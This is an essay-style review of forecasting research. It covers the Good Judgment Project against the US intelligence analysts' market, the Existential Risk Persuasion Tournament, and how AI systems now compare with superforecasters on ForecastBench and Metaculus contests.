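In a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius made the famous claim that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. AI Impacts quotes a more careful version, in which GJP beat the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent". But the stronger version has lasted, and even *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote, repeats that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

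The evidence for it is a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. They compared GJP with the analysts' market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he probably relied on earlier results.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb, reviews the study by Goldstein and colleagues. GJP's best formula for combining forecasts scored 0.15, a 34.7% improvement on the analysts' market, which scored 0.23 (lower is better). However, GJP's own prediction market only roughly matched the analysts' market, and a simple average of GJP's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Whether GJP beat the analysts therefore depended on how its forecasts were combined.

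The winning formula was picked after the results of about twenty formulas were known. This makes GJP look better than it should, but probably not by much, since several of its other methods were within 2% of the winner. The scoring may also have favored GJP's polls, because poll members had an incentive to exploit the early-closing flaw and traders in the two markets didn't.

The winning formula used forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment Inc., confirmed this in a response to the debate and conceded that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. They say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. No one can compare a superforecaster market with the analysts' market either, because the superforecasters didn't have their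 own market until year 4.

Arb's review attributes part of GJP's lead to the formula and suggests that the same formula would have made the analysts much more accurate too. That may be right, but GJP's later data suggest that the people mattered more. In year 3, all the superforecasters were in polls, so the winning formula could use their forecasts but GJP's market could not. In year 4, ordinary forecasters scored only 6% better with polls and the full formula than with a market, whereas elite crowds scored at least 20% better than ordinary ones under either system. GJP most likely won because it had found some unusually good forecasters and gave them a lot of weight.

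Even so, that wouldn't show that superforecasters are better than the best analysts. GJP had spent two years finding its best people, while the analysts' market was open to people of all abilities. A fair test would score thousands of analysts for a year, put the top 2% in teams, and compare those teams with superforecasters.

The analysts' market was also not a test of expertise. Analysts tend to be specialists, but participants chose their own questions. As a commenter on Arb's review points out, an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

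### The market against written reports

Analysts normally give their forecasts in written reports, so Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared these reports with the analysts' market. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports as questions on the market, then asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and say what probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were, on average, 11 percentage points closer to what happened than the probabilities inferred from the reports.

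Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate…*, argues that this wasn't a fair test of the reports. The five readers made their own forecasts before reading each report, and he thinks those forecasts influenced how they interpreted it. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, though from only five people.

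Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, the market scored 0.188, while the readers scored 0.194 before reading the reports and 0.150 afterward, though the difference between 0.150 and the market's score wasn't statistically significant. The probabilities that the readers took from the reports scored 0.252.

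Lehner and Stastny replied that a reader's own forecasts and interpretations would be correlated even without bias, because they concern the same events. They checked how well one reader's forecasts predicted another reader's interpretations. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. This suggests that bias explains only about 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They also argued that a report has no "true" probability apart from what its readers understand.

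This answers the charge of bias well, but it doesn't explain why individual analysts did as well as the market. If they could do that on their own, the study is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds. It is better evidence that written reports are vague, because readers' interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered.

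### What happened to the methods

Mandel called for direct tests in which analysts answer the same questions by different methods. IARPA had planned a test on analysts for ACE's fourth year, but nobody seems to have published results from such a test.

The agencies made little use of either system. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the analysts' market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's joint assessments, took over the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA, whose job is to do research, not run permanent services. Funding ended in 2020. GJP's training materials circulated among analysts, but none of the 25 officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from prediction polls in finished reports.

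Fifteen of the 25 officials blamed bureaucratic politics, including a lack of career incentives for analysts to use the forecasts. Fourteen said decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities, and twelve said people didn't know how accurate the systems were. Samotin and colleagues found most of these officials through earlier forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to the methods than other officials.

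According to a July 2026 opinion piece in Jewish World Review, Sweden's defense research agency runs a prediction poll that now sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence.

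## Do the results carry over to distant or technical questions, such as the future of AI?

ACE showed that people can forecast world events well up to about a year ahead. There is little evidence for longer periods. On one technical subject, the progress of AI, superforecasters later did worse than experts, and both groups greatly underestimated how much progress there would be. AI systems have since become about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but on short-term questions much like ACE's.

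### What ACE left out

Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, analyzed nearly 700,000 of GJP's forecasts, made between 1 and 549 days ahead. We therefore can't use them to judge how well anyone predicts events ten years away. Even within that range, forecasts made further ahead were less accurate, and superforecasters too did far worse in the first week of a question than in the last.

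Some distant questions are easier than near ones. Japan's population in ten years is probably easier to predict than next month's oil price. The bigger difficulty with distant questions is the lack of feedback. GJP found its best forecasters by scoring them on dozens of questions a year, and it tuned its formula on past results. Nobody can do either with questions about 2050. The best substitute is to pick people who do well on short-term questions and hope that their skill carries over.

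IARPA also chose only questions that could be settled from a published source. That rule allows a question like "Will Serbia become an official candidate for EU membership by 31 December?" but excludes one like "Will AI be good for workers?", though a government might care more about the answer to the second.

### Rare events

Nassim Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and several co-authors have argued that forecasting tournaments miss what matters most. A few extreme events cause most of the damage from wars, pandemics and financial crashes. A question about whether an epidemic will kill more than 10,000 people has the same answer whether 11,000 people die or 11 million. A forecaster could do very well on questions like this and still leave a government unprepared for an epidemic that kills millions.

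The Brier score makes the problem worse, because it barely penalizes errors about unlikely events. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a forecaster says 0.1%. The forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, but it raises the expected score by only 2 × (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00016. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% raises it by 0.02, over a hundred times as much. The error can also go unnoticed for a long time. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who correctly said 1%.

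A logarithmic score works better here. On the scale that the forecasting site Metaculus uses, the first mistake lowers the score by 1.4 points on average and the second lowers it by 2.0. But there are still too few disasters to learn from.

Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague replied that Taleb was posing a false choice, because governments can prepare for shocks that nobody sees coming and still want better probabilities for everything else. They added that tournaments can ask about early signs of larger dangers. This is a good defense of holding tournaments, but it isn't evidence that superforecasters can estimate very small probabilities well, and ACE had too few rare events to provide that evidence.

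### The heirs of ACE

Much of the forecasting of AI now happens at two organizations that use methods similar to ACE's. One of them, Metaculus, combines its users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median weighted toward recent forecasts. It also pays "Pro" forecasters, whom it chooses for their past accuracy and clear reasoning, much as GJP picked superforecasters on their results. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the Community Prediction has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

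Metaculus avoids the flaw in how ACE scored questions that closed early. In its contests between people and AI systems, for example, it scores only the forecast that stands when forecasting closes, so ending early doesn't change how much a question counts.

The other organization is the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found. It has taken ACE's methods to the questions that ACE left out.

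### Superforecasters and experts on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included both superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

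In a tournament on existential risk, months of argument barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In the tournament's main report, from 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Part of the gap may reflect who took part, since AI researchers who sign up for such a tournament probably worry about existential risk more than their colleagues do.

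Accuracy on the short-term questions did not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on them with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast the previous three years well were about as worried about extinction as people who had forecast them badly.

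### Three years ahead

Those 38 questions also provide some of the best evidence on how well superforecasters predict events several years ahead. Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two trivial rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

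The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits a rule that predicts more of the same. ACE's questions gave skilled forecasters more chances to stand out.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a larger study, which analyzed about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Events generally happened about as often as the combined forecasts implied, although there was systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. This is evidence of good calibration, but not of good resolution. The overall match doesn't establish that forecasts made years ahead were as good as those made a day ahead.

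### How they did on AI

Four of the tournament's questions asked how quickly AI would improve. Three concerned standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

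| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts' view by a factor of only two to four.

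The experts may have led on AI because they are optimistic about technology in general and AI progress sped up, rather than because they knew more. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

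Even so, the results are a good reason not to defer to superforecasters about AI. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which works well for coups and elections but probably misled them in a field changing so quickly.

Arb had anticipated this problem in its early 2022 review of forecasters and experts. The reviewers suggested that predicting what larger AI models will be able to do takes some understanding of how they work. They proposed recruiting machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and keeping those who scored well. They gave the idea only a 40% chance of being right, because they had found so few studies that compared generalists with experts.

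Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes a related argument that knowledge might matter more for AI than for other subjects. Leagues design sports to be unpredictable by giving teams similar players and equal conditions. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend much less on chance, so someone who understood both AI and economics well enough could be close to certain. But perhaps nobody understands them that well yet. In 2022, for example, AI experts gave the olympiad result less than a one-in-eleven chance.

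The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

In the meantime, the institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In its February 2026 report, the superforecasters were the most bullish group on one question about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports their median forecast that AI systems would beat superforecasters on the institute's own test by 2028. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complains that the institute's summary differs greatly from the full report. Within five months, several AI systems were roughly matching superforecasters on the test, so the 2028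 forecast may prove too late.

### AI systems as forecasters

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve language models on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024, giving them news summaries. The questions resolved 38 days later on average. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135 on the 0-to-1 scale. Lu compared this with 0.149 for a human crowd, but that crowd had answered different questions, so o3's lead is uncertain. Metaculus's paid experts did significantly better than the models.

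Other researchers had already claimed that AI matched top forecasters, mostly after testing models on past events. In such tests, a model may have learned the answer in training or may find it in a search, and this is hard to prevent. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, rejects those claims as inconclusive for this reason. Two ongoing contests avoid the problem by asking only about future events.

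Karger, Bastani, Tetlock and colleagues created the ForecastBench test at the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from public data such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. It projected that the best model would match superforecasters in late 2026.

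AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which are more like ACE's because they often require judgment about one-off events.

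*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared forecasters' scores on market questions with the score from copying the market's price. Forecasters on these questions see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. On a scale where higher is better, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August and superforecasters scored 75.6, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none did significantly better. Most AI systems would therefore have done better by copying the price, and the evidence that even the two leaders improve on it is fairly weak.

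The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because it rests on one set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and reports that language models haven't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it notes the sample is small. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

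**Metaculus's contests.** These come closer to a fair race, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each of 99 questions, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI systems, or bots, forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions and combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bots' score on a question was then

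100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column converts each season's average into a typical gap. It shows the probability the bots would have assigned to the right answer if the Pros had assigned it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
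|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a near tie between Pros and bots in the summer. In Wilson's combined ranking of people and bots, individual Pros still took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

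Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

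### What the bots borrowed

Many of these systems use methods similar to GJP's. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the prizewinners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest combined several forecasts for each question. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines the forecasts of several models. Choosing the best forecasters also still helps. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best.

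Some systems also use Platt scaling, which is similar to extremizing. It converts a probability to the logarithm of its odds, multiplies this by one number and adds another. If the second number is zero, this is the same as raising the odds to a power, as GJP did. Metaculus's researchers found that Platt scaling would have improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

Bots often score better when they avoid extreme forecasts. In the autumn contest, 38% of the winners capped how high or low their bots' forecasts could go, and these winners tended to score better than the others. Under a logarithmic score, a bot that misreads a question and forecasts 99.9% can lose a whole season's gains, while a correct forecast of 99.9% scores only slightly better than a correct forecast of 97%.

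The bots use ACE's methods and share its limits. Every question in Metaculus's spring contest resolved within about five months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI equal or superior to top humans on traditional questions, and argues that researchers now need to learn how quickly its performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions. One might ask how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to score, whether people or machines make them, because only one side wins the election and nobody sees what the market would have done if the other had won.
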